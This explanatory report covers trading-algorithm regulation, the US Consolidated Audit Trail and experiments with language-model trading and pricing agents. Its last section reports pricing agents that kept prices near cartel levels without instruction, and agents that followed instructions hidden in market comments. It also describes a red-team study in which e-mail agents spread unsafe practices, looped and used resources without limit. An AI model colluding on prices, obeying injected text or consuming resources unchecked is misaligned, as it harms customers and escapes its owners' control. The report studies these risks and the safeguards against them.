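The European Union requires trading firms to test their algorithms as well as limit them. The main law is MiFID II, which governs financial markets. Two sets of detailed standards supplement it, RTS 6 for trading firms and RTS 7 for trading venues. The FCA also applies RTS 6 in the UK.

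A firm must first pass what regulators call conformance testing, which checks that its algorithm works with the trading venue's systems. *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the venues' standards, describes this as a check of the most basic functions, such as whether the algorithm exchanges data correctly with the venue and interacts as expected with the program that matches buyers and sellers. An algorithm with a terrible strategy can still pass. The fund company's sell program in 2010 presumably would have, since it placed thousands of valid orders.

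The firm must also check that its algorithm behaves as intended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works when the market is under stress. Many firms do this in a simulated market. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This capacity test doesn't check whether the orders make sense.

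A firm has to retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms also consider retesting when they use an algorithm in another market, replace a data feed or retrain a machine-learning component.

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets the firm immediately cancel its unfilled orders at all venues. If another company supplies or runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to stop it without that company's consent. At Knight, a kill switch would have prevented only the losses that came after someone used it.

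Once a year, the firm must assess its own algorithms, controls and compliance and write a validation report. The US rule similarly requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's controls comply. Five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied, and nobody noticed the difference.

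### Competitors' programs are missing from the tests

None of these duties requires a firm to test its algorithm against other firms' live algorithms. Conformance tests cover only the connection to the venue. The draft RTS 7 requires venues to keep their test systems strictly separate from live trading or to allow tests only outside trading hours, so that a faulty program can't do harm. This separation is sensible, but it also keeps competitors' live programs out of the tests.

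The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some firms simulate invented stressful scenarios, some replay past periods of market stress, and others combine the two. A replay of the 2010 crash can show whether a new program would cope with such a crash, but not whether it would help cause one.

A firm's program first interacts with competitors' live programs when it starts trading. The FCA found that firms introduce new algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades that staff examine closely. These trades do test interaction, but only for small orders on an ordinary day. The fund company's sell program caused little trouble at first in 2010, so a few small pilot trades on a calm morning would have given no warning of the crash.

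### What the regulators' reviews found

After the crash of May 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how EU firms limit their orders. Most firms had such controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). In February 2026, ESMA published non-binding guidance. ESMA regards hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA also says firms should collect statistics on how often their limits are triggered and review them periodically. A regular review could have caught Citigroup's outdated 15% threshold.

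The FCA's review of ten UK firms that trade with their own money was more positive. The FCA found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Many firms ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit, which is the separation the Market Access Rule is meant to achieve.

Testing was weaker. Some firms' simulations "lacked sophistication" or seemed to cover too few market conditions. Some firms carried out tests but had no documented testing procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and in some cases didn't understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, says the regulator used attestations with two firms. Attestations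 are formal confirmations that a firm is making the required improvements.

The two reviews may differ because of who took part. Ten specialised trading firms, which depend on their algorithms for most of their income, may well control them better than the average investment firm does. The FCA also relied largely on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, and Knight, too, had concluded in its self-assessment that its controls were sufficient.

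### Simulating a whole market

A regulator or exchange could simulate a whole market to test how trading programs interact before they trade with real money. It would run many programs together in an artificial order book, add a large sale or a false price, and see whether the disturbance fades or grows. It could then repeat the run without one type of program to learn which reactions make the disturbance grow. Central banks have already built small simulations, described below, with language models as traders.

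The simplest version would use stand-ins for the main types of trader, so the regulator wouldn't need any firm's code. Wrong guesses about the firms' rules would matter most in a crisis. Two stand-ins for the same market maker could behave identically on an ordinary day, yet one might stop trading after a 3% fall and the other after an 8% fall. Liquidity would then disappear during a 5% fall only if the regulator had used the first.

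A test with the firms' real programs would be more convincing, but firms have good reason to keep them secret. If a competitor knows that a program will sell at $38, that competitor can sell first and buy back at a lower price. The exchange could run the programs in a sealed system where no firm sees another's code. Even then, a firm could send unusual orders during the test and learn about its competitors from how their programs react.

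Firms could instead keep their programs on their own computers and connect them to a test exchange at the weekend. US firms already take part in shared tests of halt messages, but those tests don't require them to reveal how they trade. To protect its strategy or impress the regulator, a firm could test a more cautious version of its program than the one it trades with. Joint tests also create a risk that firms will use test data in live trading, as Knight did with data from a weekend test.

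A successful test would soon be out of date. If each of 40 firms makes one important change a month, the combination of programs in the market changes about twice every trading day. The regulator would have to repeat the simulation often or accept that its results apply to an earlier combination of programs.

More modestly, a regulator could collect only the values at which programs stop trading. The FCA found that many firms keep detailed inventories of their algorithms, in some cases with the risk limits for each one. A regulator could learn from these lists that, say, 30 of 40 market makers would withdraw after the same 5% fall, as many did at about the same time in 2010. The firms wouldn't have to reveal how they decide what to buy or sell. The lists would help a regulator spot cases where many programs react to a common signal, but not loops between different strategies, such as the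 sell program's response to the high-frequency traders' resales.

A regulator would still need a simulation for those loops, and a way to tell whether it is realistic. It could simulate a past crash and compare the result with what each trader did at the time, which would require records from every venue where they traded.

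## Market-wide records of orders and trades

Regulators had no market-wide records of orders and trades for the US stock market in May 2010, which is partly why their full account of the flash crash took nearly five months. The heads of the SEC and the CFTC thanked their staff for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants" (SEC, 2010).

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who did what, complete enough to reconstruct an event. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one for the whole market, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It covers US shares and listed options, and regulators can use it to follow an order from broker to broker and exchange to exchange.

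In 2010, regulators had only partial records of orders and trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) recounts that they originally collected trading data on blue paper questionnaires. The electronic version, which dates from the late 1980s, is still called "blue sheets". It contains only completed trades, so it can't show an offer that a market maker withdrew. FINRA also had an audit trail of orders for Nasdaq shares, and the options exchanges had another.

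Combining these sources was slow and led to errors, because the records often had no identifier in common. Suppose a broker calls an order A17 and the exchange calls it X803. If neither records the other's identifier, an investigator has to match the two records by share, price, size and time. This may work on a quiet day, but during the second wave of the flash crash many customers were trying to sell the same shares within seconds of each other, so an order could have had dozens of plausible matches.

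### One order, from the customer to the exchange

Brokers and exchanges must report to the CAT when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or execute it. The reports include the share, the price, the size, whether the order is to buy or sell, and any special instructions. FINRA CAT, a subsidiary of FINRA, runs the database.

Suppose Ana asks broker A to sell 500 shares for at least $40 each. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends 300 shares to exchange X and 200 to exchange Y. With invented times and order numbers, the reports look like this:

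| Time | Event | Who reports it | Order numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Ana's order arrives | Broker A | A17 |
| 10:00:00.010 | A passes the order to B | Brokers A and B | A17, B52 |
| 10:00:00.015 | B sends 300 shares to X | Broker B and exchange X | B52, X803 |
| 10:00:00.015 | B sends 200 shares to Y | Broker B and exchange Y | B52, Y266 |
| 10:00:00.020 | X sells 300 shares at $40 | Exchange X | X803 |
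| 10:00:30.000 | Ana cancels the other 200 | Brokers A and B, exchange Y | A17, B52, Y266 |

When an order moves from one firm to another, both firms report it. FINRA CAT uses these paired reports to connect A17 to B52, and B52 to X803 and Y266. It then gives all the reports one shared number, the CAT-Order-ID. An investigator who searches for that number sees the whole history of Ana's order without asking the brokers or exchanges for records.

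The chain breaks if a firm in the middle doesn't report. Without broker B's reports, nothing connects A17 to X803. A voluntary system would probably have many such gaps, and firms with something to hide would have the most reason to stay out. The SEC therefore made reporting compulsory by requiring the exchanges and FINRA to impose reporting rules on their members.

Some exceptions remain. Traders on exchange floors don't have to report spoken offers until 31 July 2030. Brokers that combine several customers' orders into one large order have until January 2028 to start linking it to the original orders if their computer systems don't already connect them.

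### Clocks and formats

In Ana's case, the order numbers show the sequence of events even if the firms' clocks disagree, because B can't receive an order before A sends it. To tell whether one firm's trade caused another's reaction, though, an investigator has to rely on the clocks. Suppose a market maker withdraws its offers on exchange X at 10:00:00.021, and a different firm sells on exchange Y at 10:00:00.024. The withdrawal seems to have come first. But if Y's clock is 5 milliseconds fast, the sale happened at 10:00:00.019 and may have caused the withdrawal.

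The current rules set requirements for synchronising clocks. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would keep these requirements and apply some of them to the exchanges and FINRA for the first time, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

Differences in data format are a less serious problem, but they add to the cost. FINRA CAT accepts reports in several formats and must use computing power to convert them. The SEC says its staff have found that this can also make the data harder to interpret. It asks whether everyone should use a common standard such as FIX, which many firms already use to send orders.

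### Customer numbers instead of names

An investigator also needs to recognise the same customer at different brokers. If Ana sells through three brokers, her orders could look like those of three unrelated people, because each broker assigns its own account numbers.

The original plan was to collect names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers, but critics objected to a government database with so much information about ordinary investors. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argues that collecting it violated the constitutional right to privacy. In 2020, the SEC dropped social security numbers and birth dates. In February 2025, it also dropped names, addresses and birth years for US citizens and residents trading as individuals. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains that hackers could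 use these details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026, the SEC extended the change to foreign customers and companies and allowed details already in the database to be deleted.

The CAT can still link Ana's records across brokers. Each broker converts her social security number into a code and reports only the code. A separate system converts that code into a customer number that is the same at every broker. Foreign customers are harder to track because they may use different identity documents at different brokers and end up with several numbers.

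A stable number for each trader is usually enough to explain a crash. Kirilenko and his colleagues learned how high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May 2010 without knowing whose accounts they were studying. To prosecute somebody, however, investigators need a name, which they now have to request from the broker. Brokers usually have ten business days to answer a blue sheet request.

Removing names from the CAT may also have moved some of the privacy risk elsewhere. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers and exchanges, told the SEC that one blue sheet response can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. FINRA is considering a new system through which regulators could request particular customers' details.

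Only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may search the CAT, and only for regulatory purposes. Exchanges can't use other firms' data commercially, and people suing a broker can't use it as evidence. These restrictions protect traders' privacy and strategies, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check a regulator's explanation of a crash. Economists did this after 2010 using CME's trading records.

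### Live monitoring and later reconstruction

Brokers and exchanges have until 8 a.m. the next day to report. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade. Firms have until the third day to correct errors, and the corrected and linked records are due on the sixth day. The flash crash was largely over by 3:08 p.m., about 17 hours before the first reports would have been due under this schedule.

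Even if firms reported instantly, people couldn't analyse the data fast enough to stop a crash that lasts a few minutes. Only an automatic measure, such as a trading halt, could take effect in time.

An exchange can monitor trading on its own market as it happens, but it can't follow a customer's orders at other exchanges. If a trader posts misleading sell orders on exchange X and buys on exchange Y, neither exchange's data shows the whole scheme.

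The SEC also has its own tool, the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS), which combines public share prices with more detailed data feeds that exchanges sell. An analyst can use MIDAS to see when offers to buy a share disappeared, but can't trace an order to the broker and customer it came from.

| Source | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange's own systems | Orders on that exchange, as they arrive | No orders from other exchanges |
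| MIDAS | Offers and trades in shares, from exchanges' data feeds | No link to the original order |
| Blue sheets | Completed trades, with customers' names | No cancelled orders, and brokers must first answer a request |
| CAT | Orders and trades at all US brokers and exchanges | Up to six days' delay, and no names |

With the CAT, regulators in 2010 could have had linked records of share trading before they published their preliminary findings on 18 May. The records would have been most useful for the second wave, among individual shares. They would have shown which firms cancelled their offers, in what order, and where orders went after the New York Stock Exchange slowed them down.

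The CAT would have been less useful for the first wave, because it doesn't cover futures. CME had good records of E-mini trading, but those records don't use the CAT's customer numbers, so investigators would still have had to work out which arbitrage traders were buying E-minis in Chicago while selling shares elsewhere.

A complete record also doesn't explain why a program acted as it did. It might show that a market maker withdrew all its offers 40 milliseconds after a 5% fall. The cause could have been an automatic stop, a loss limit or a broken data feed, and investigators would have to ask the firm which it was.

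### What regulators have used it for

The best-documented use of CAT data is in enforcement. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC cited the data when it prosecuted an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. A front-runner learns that somebody is about to place a large order and trades first, to profit when that order moves the price. To prove front-running, investigators have to show which order came first, and the orders are often placed through different brokers.

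Regulators also use the CAT to investigate spoofing, an offence to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, because, unlike blue sheets, the CAT includes cancelled orders.

It is harder to judge how much the CAT would speed up the explanation of a crash. The US crashes and halts of 2010, 2015 and 2020 all happened before it was complete, and it doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges like those in the October 2025 crash. The exchanges that have to help pay for the CAT still clearly find it useful. According to *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026), they told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" if it disappeared.

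Regulators could also use the CAT to improve trading halts. It must give them access to data on halts and each share's price bands, as well as on orders. They could check whether the same customers sell faster as a share approaches the edge of its band, which would be more direct evidence of a magnet effect than index movements.

### Twelve years of construction

The SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the creation of the CAT, on 11 July 2012. It approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT on 15 November 2016 and, in 2020, allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. FINRA shut down its older audit trail in September 2021, and the exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024. The SEC admits that it hadn't expected the work to take eight years after it approved the plan.

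It had also expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much.

Most of the overrun seems to come from there being more data than planned. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the actual cost per million records was about $1.60, less than the planned $3.80 or so. Options contributed to the growth, as their price quotes rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

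Critics therefore do better to ask whether regulators need all these records, and for how long. The exchanges cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million, partly by taking longer to link orders and storing less data. They are now allowed to delete most records after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. Six months would have been barely enough for the 2010 investigation, and three years would have been too short for the case against Sarao, which the authorities brought almost five years after the crash. However, brokers have to keep some of their own records for longer.

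### Who pays and who decides

The organisations that ran the CAT had limited reason to save money. Each exchange has a vote on how to run the CAT, and FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote, but a funding model that the SEC approved in 2023 let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers.

The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the model. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court did so mainly because the SEC hadn't adequately justified letting exchanges shift their costs to brokers. The decision left the CAT without its source of income, so the exchanges and FINRA kept it running with reserves they had already collected.

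In March 2026, the SEC approved a temporary model that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Exchanges can't introduce a new fee to pass their third directly on to brokers. The American Securities Association challenged this model in court within days.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to keep the CAT and take direct control of it. Brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data, and the SEC would pay for the system with money from Congress. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for brokers and banks, supports the proposal. Some critics had wanted to abolish the CAT. CNA notes that Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, contributed to Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called for abolishing it.

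Public funding would require the SEC to defend the budget in Congress, which would give it a reason to weigh the value of each type of record against its cost. But the CAT still wouldn't be free for traders. According to the National Law Review, the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and their customers.

The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. In August 2026, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027. That leaves little room for delay, because the CAT can't bill brokers after 31 March 2028, and they currently pay two thirds of its costs.

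## Experiments with interacting language-model agents

The evidence on AI agents comes mostly from simulations rather than accidents in real markets, because companies and consumers still mainly use agents for tasks that don't include making trades or payments. In these simulations, models from competing developers often react to the same news in the same way. Some also react to each other's trades or prices, which can create a feedback loop.

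### How much agents trade and buy today

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from 30 June, Breeden (2026) says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. She says shoppers and merchants have mainly used agents for recommendations, with a person completing the purchase, but companies are working to automate that final step. She describes AI agents amplifying a market fall as a future risk and doesn't mention any crash they have already caused.

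Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster than trading firms are. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade without asking their owners.

### From 324 answers to a simulated market

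To find out what many such agents might do together, Wang and Saxena first measured the trading decisions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received each of 108 market descriptions three times and had to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. In each description, the model already owned 300 shares, which it had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The descriptions covered three companies and nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6%. Half also contained an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

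DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, and DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its shares were already at a loss. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation too, but it often bought more after a fall if it had only just bought its shares.

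The models also sold in response to hoaxes drawn from real cases. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything when they received a similar release about another company. Another test used a false tweet about Barack Obama that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and usually pointed out that the tweet was a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead of naming Obama, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently recognised the original hoax from its training data, so testing a model with famous hoaxes can make it look safer than it is.

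Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth exactly $100. Each simulated agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular open-source trading agent needs. It buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured from one of the three models. The market also contains value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If somebody sells at a steady pace, the price settles where the value traders buy just as fast:

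dollars below $100 = shares sold per second / 80

A seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%.

### One false headline

Without agents, the false report about an investigation lowers the price by only 0.1%. The price falls by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it falls that far in every run, whichever of the three models they follow. With 400 agents, the lowest price averages about 9.6% below the share's true value.

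The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, as many as the steady seller, but they sell much faster. The report reaches 14 out of 15 agents. If they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell about 467 shares a second, which lowers the price by about $5.80 according to the formula. The rest of the fall probably occurs because the agents sell in blocks of 300 shares and the simulated market becomes less liquid when prices are volatile. Without this loss of liquidity, 200 DeepSeek agents never caused a crash, but 400 still always did.

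The harm here came mainly from a common signal. Luna's agents ignore price changes unless there is a headline, yet 400 of them caused the same 9.6% fall. They would probably have caused a crash even if they couldn't see the effect of each other's trades.

### Agents that sell because the price falls

In another test, without false news, an outside trader sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as the Dow lost in the 2010 flash crash. Adding 400 Luna agents to the market makes no difference. With 400 Gemini agents the price falls by 10.8%, and with 400 DeepSeek agents by 17.3%.

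The DeepSeek agents create a feedback loop. The outside seller lowers the price, which puts some agents at a loss, so they sell. Their sales lower the price further and put more agents at a loss. If we treat every part of the fall as causing a fixed fraction of further falls, the loop multiplier *m* follows from

9.2 / (1 − *m*) = 17.3

which gives an *m* of about 0.47. This is only a rough average, since an agent that has sold all its shares can't sell again.

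Small changes to the agents can strengthen the loop. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%, because the value traders had less time to buy between the agents' decisions. Wang and Saxena also added a sentence to each Luna agent's instructions describing its investor, such as a retiree or a momentum trader (someone who follows price trends). The 400 Luna agents had previously had no effect on the outside seller's crash, but with this change they deepened it to 12.7%.

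### Why the US exchange pause doesn't start

The researchers also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the US rule for individual shares. Its trading pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price.

Suppose the price falls evenly over four minutes from $100 to $91.80, close to the average low for 400 DeepSeek agents with the rule switched on. One minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $95.90 give a five-minute average of $96.72. The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.88. The price has only just reached the limit when the agents run out of shares to sell. It would have to stay there for 15 seconds to trigger a pause, but the value traders' purchases soon raise it.

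This case is so close that details of the rule could change the result. The simulated limit seems to follow the average continuously, whereas the real reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%. The real limit could therefore be almost a dollar higher, and the price might reach it early enough to start a pause. But the simulated share is about as liquid as a thinly traded one, and most thinly traded shares have a 10% band, which would be less likely to trigger a pause.

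In the crash caused by the outside seller, the pause did start, twice per run on average. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 12.9%.

### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested three other safeguards, which work inside the agents' own trading systems. An automatic freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check prevents agents from acting on a report unless another source confirms it.

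The table shows the average lowest point, as a percentage below $100, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False headline | Outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *9.2%* |

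The source check works only for the headline, because the other crash involves no news. It would also be hard to implement well. The hoaxes the researchers replayed came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so a program that only checked whether the source looked official would probably have accepted them all.

Hard limits alone didn't stop every headline crash, because agents could sell all their shares before any of them had lost 3%. The limits worked better against the feedback loop, in which agents sell only after losing money.

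An agent that reaches its limit stops trading but keeps its shares. When the researchers replaced the limits with stop-loss orders, which sell the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed more agents past their limit, as in the cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025.

The freeze also has false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini trades more in a calm market. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented most of the damage.

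Builders of trading agents don't seem to use these safeguards much. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs and found none with a halt that bypasses the language model. Seven came with code, and none of that code enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. A US broker would still have to apply its own limits to an agent's orders, but an order to sell $30,000 of shares would normally pass them.

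### How realistic the simulated crashes are

The paper is a preprint, and its market is far simpler than a real one. Agents trade a single stock, whose true value is constant in the main tests, and each owns the same number of shares. They can only buy, sell or hold. An agent with a search tool could look for confirmation before selling, which might prevent some of the sales prompted by headlines.

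The agents also sell everything in a single order. If they instead split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer cause a crash after the headline, but 400 or more still do in every run. If each agent has its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crash the market in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Both changes raise the number of agents needed for a crash.

It also takes more agents to crash a more liquid market. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's reported agent accounts, but they would all have to own shares in the same company, receive the same false report and react to it within minutes. This is less likely for an ordinary company than for one popular with small investors.

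Results that depend on rare decisions are the least certain. The researchers had only nine answers for each market situation, so they repeatedly resampled them to see how much the results changed. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the outside seller's crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples. But when 800 Gemini agents faced a smaller sell-off, the share of runs with a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

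The headline result is more reliable because it held up in a separate test, where Luna itself made each agent's decisions after the headline, using prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the measured probabilities.

### Different models, similar trades

The three models reacted to the headline in much the same way, even though they come from competing developers. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that different language models often give the same wrong answer.

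In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also make similar trades. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the share's price and its value. They then compared the rest for all 21 pairs. The more capable the two models were on average, the more alike they traded. Whether both came from the same company made no significant difference.

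The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. Less capable models may also answer more randomly, which would make their trades less similar even if the models had the same biases.

Similar errors are a problem because they don't cancel out. If *N* traders make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

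(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the part of the variance divided by *N* but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half the variance. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

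Similar behaviour can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's value suddenly rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed the value more closely when more of the traders were language models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that language models usually kept prices near a share's true value in a type of experiment where human traders often produce bubbles and crashes.

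The benefit disappeared when the information was false. In another test, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of traders that bought and sold at random. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether models follow instructions hidden in the information they receive.

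Each of these simulated markets contained only one family of models, but Wang and Saxena also tested a mix of their three models. After the false headline, 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92% of runs, as often as 200 DeepSeek agents. In the outside seller's crash, 400 mixed agents deepened the fall to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. The fall was smaller because a third of the mixed agents followed Luna and didn't sell when the price fell. Using different models therefore helps only if they react differently to the event. A regulator that only counted developers could overestimate how varied the agents in a market are.

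### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Language models can also affect each other through prices without causing a crash. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026) reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Fish and colleagues tested language models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used for simpler learning programs, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92.

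Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each could see both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next decision. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, and the agents couldn't message each other.

Both agents soon charged more than the competitive price of 1.47. When their instructions emphasised profit, their combined profits came close to those of a cartel. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually leads to more sales, the average price fell to about 1.69, still well above the competitive price. At one price change every 15 minutes, 300 periods would take about three days, while the simpler programs would need about 24 years.

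In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that emphasised profit. The average price was 1.79, about 71% of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price. Average profits rose less, about 43% of the way to the cartel level.

The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Some included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

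Telling the agents to prefer profits now to profits later had almost no effect on this behaviour, although it should have made future retaliation less of a deterrent. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) advises caution about calling such prices collusion, because language models may charge more than the competitive price even when they aren't cooperating. Fish and colleagues partly answer this objection. An agent with the profit-focused instructions charged less when its competitor's instructions mentioned the benefits of lower prices than when both had the same instructions. Its prices therefore depended on the other agent's behaviour, which makes this a case of interaction, and customers pay more whether or not it is also collusion.

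Both sellers used the same model in these experiments, so the results don't show whether, say, a GPT agent and a Claude agent would also keep prices high.

### Quick offers and repeated e-mails

Other experiments let agents exchange messages as well as prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft. Customers' agents search for fictional restaurants and contractors, ask the businesses' agents questions, receive offers and pay. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked ideally. Their performance dropped sharply as the market grew.

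All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. If real shopping agents behave this way, a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. Its competitors would then need faster agents too, much as trading firms need faster programs.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents that had real e-mail accounts and access to a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make them misbehave. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Among other problems, agents spread unsafe practices to each other, repeated actions in loops and used computing resources without limit. The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong, so their results don't show how often these problems would occur in ordinary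 use.

One problem arose with only a single agent. Its owner told it to check its e-mail and reply when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers eventually fixed this by letting it reply only to unread messages.

That fix wouldn't stop two agents from answering each other forever, because every reply arrives as a new unread message. They would need a limit on replies to the same address, like the one for out-of-office programs. Such a loop may be less likely than it sounds, since the agents rarely acted on their own and usually asked people for detailed instructions, but more independent agents would have more opportunities to start one.

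### A simulation for central banks

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will simulate a market in which language models manage investment portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike.

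This comparison could help separate the language models' effect from the market's. If both types of manager sell after the same fall, the cause may be a shared loss limit or a lack of buyers. If only the language models sell, their training or instructions are a more likely cause. Breeden says researchers can also use the work to explore whether such markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches. The launch announcement gives no results, but BIS plans to publish a proof-of-concept report.

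## Which remedies could carry over to AI agents

The remedies described so far relied on features of the systems they were built for. An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers, and a sender on the Internet can slow down because a lost packet is a sign of a full queue. AI agents often interact without a central system that can stop them all or a comparably clear sign of trouble.

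| | Flash crash, 2010 | Fly book on Amazon, 2011 | Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Congestion collapse, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the programs | Many trading firms | Two booksellers or their software suppliers | Competing exchanges and trading firms | Several groups of programmers, including Berkeley's |
| What connected them | Prices and trading volume | Each other's asking price | Coin prices and the value of collateral | Queues in shared routers |
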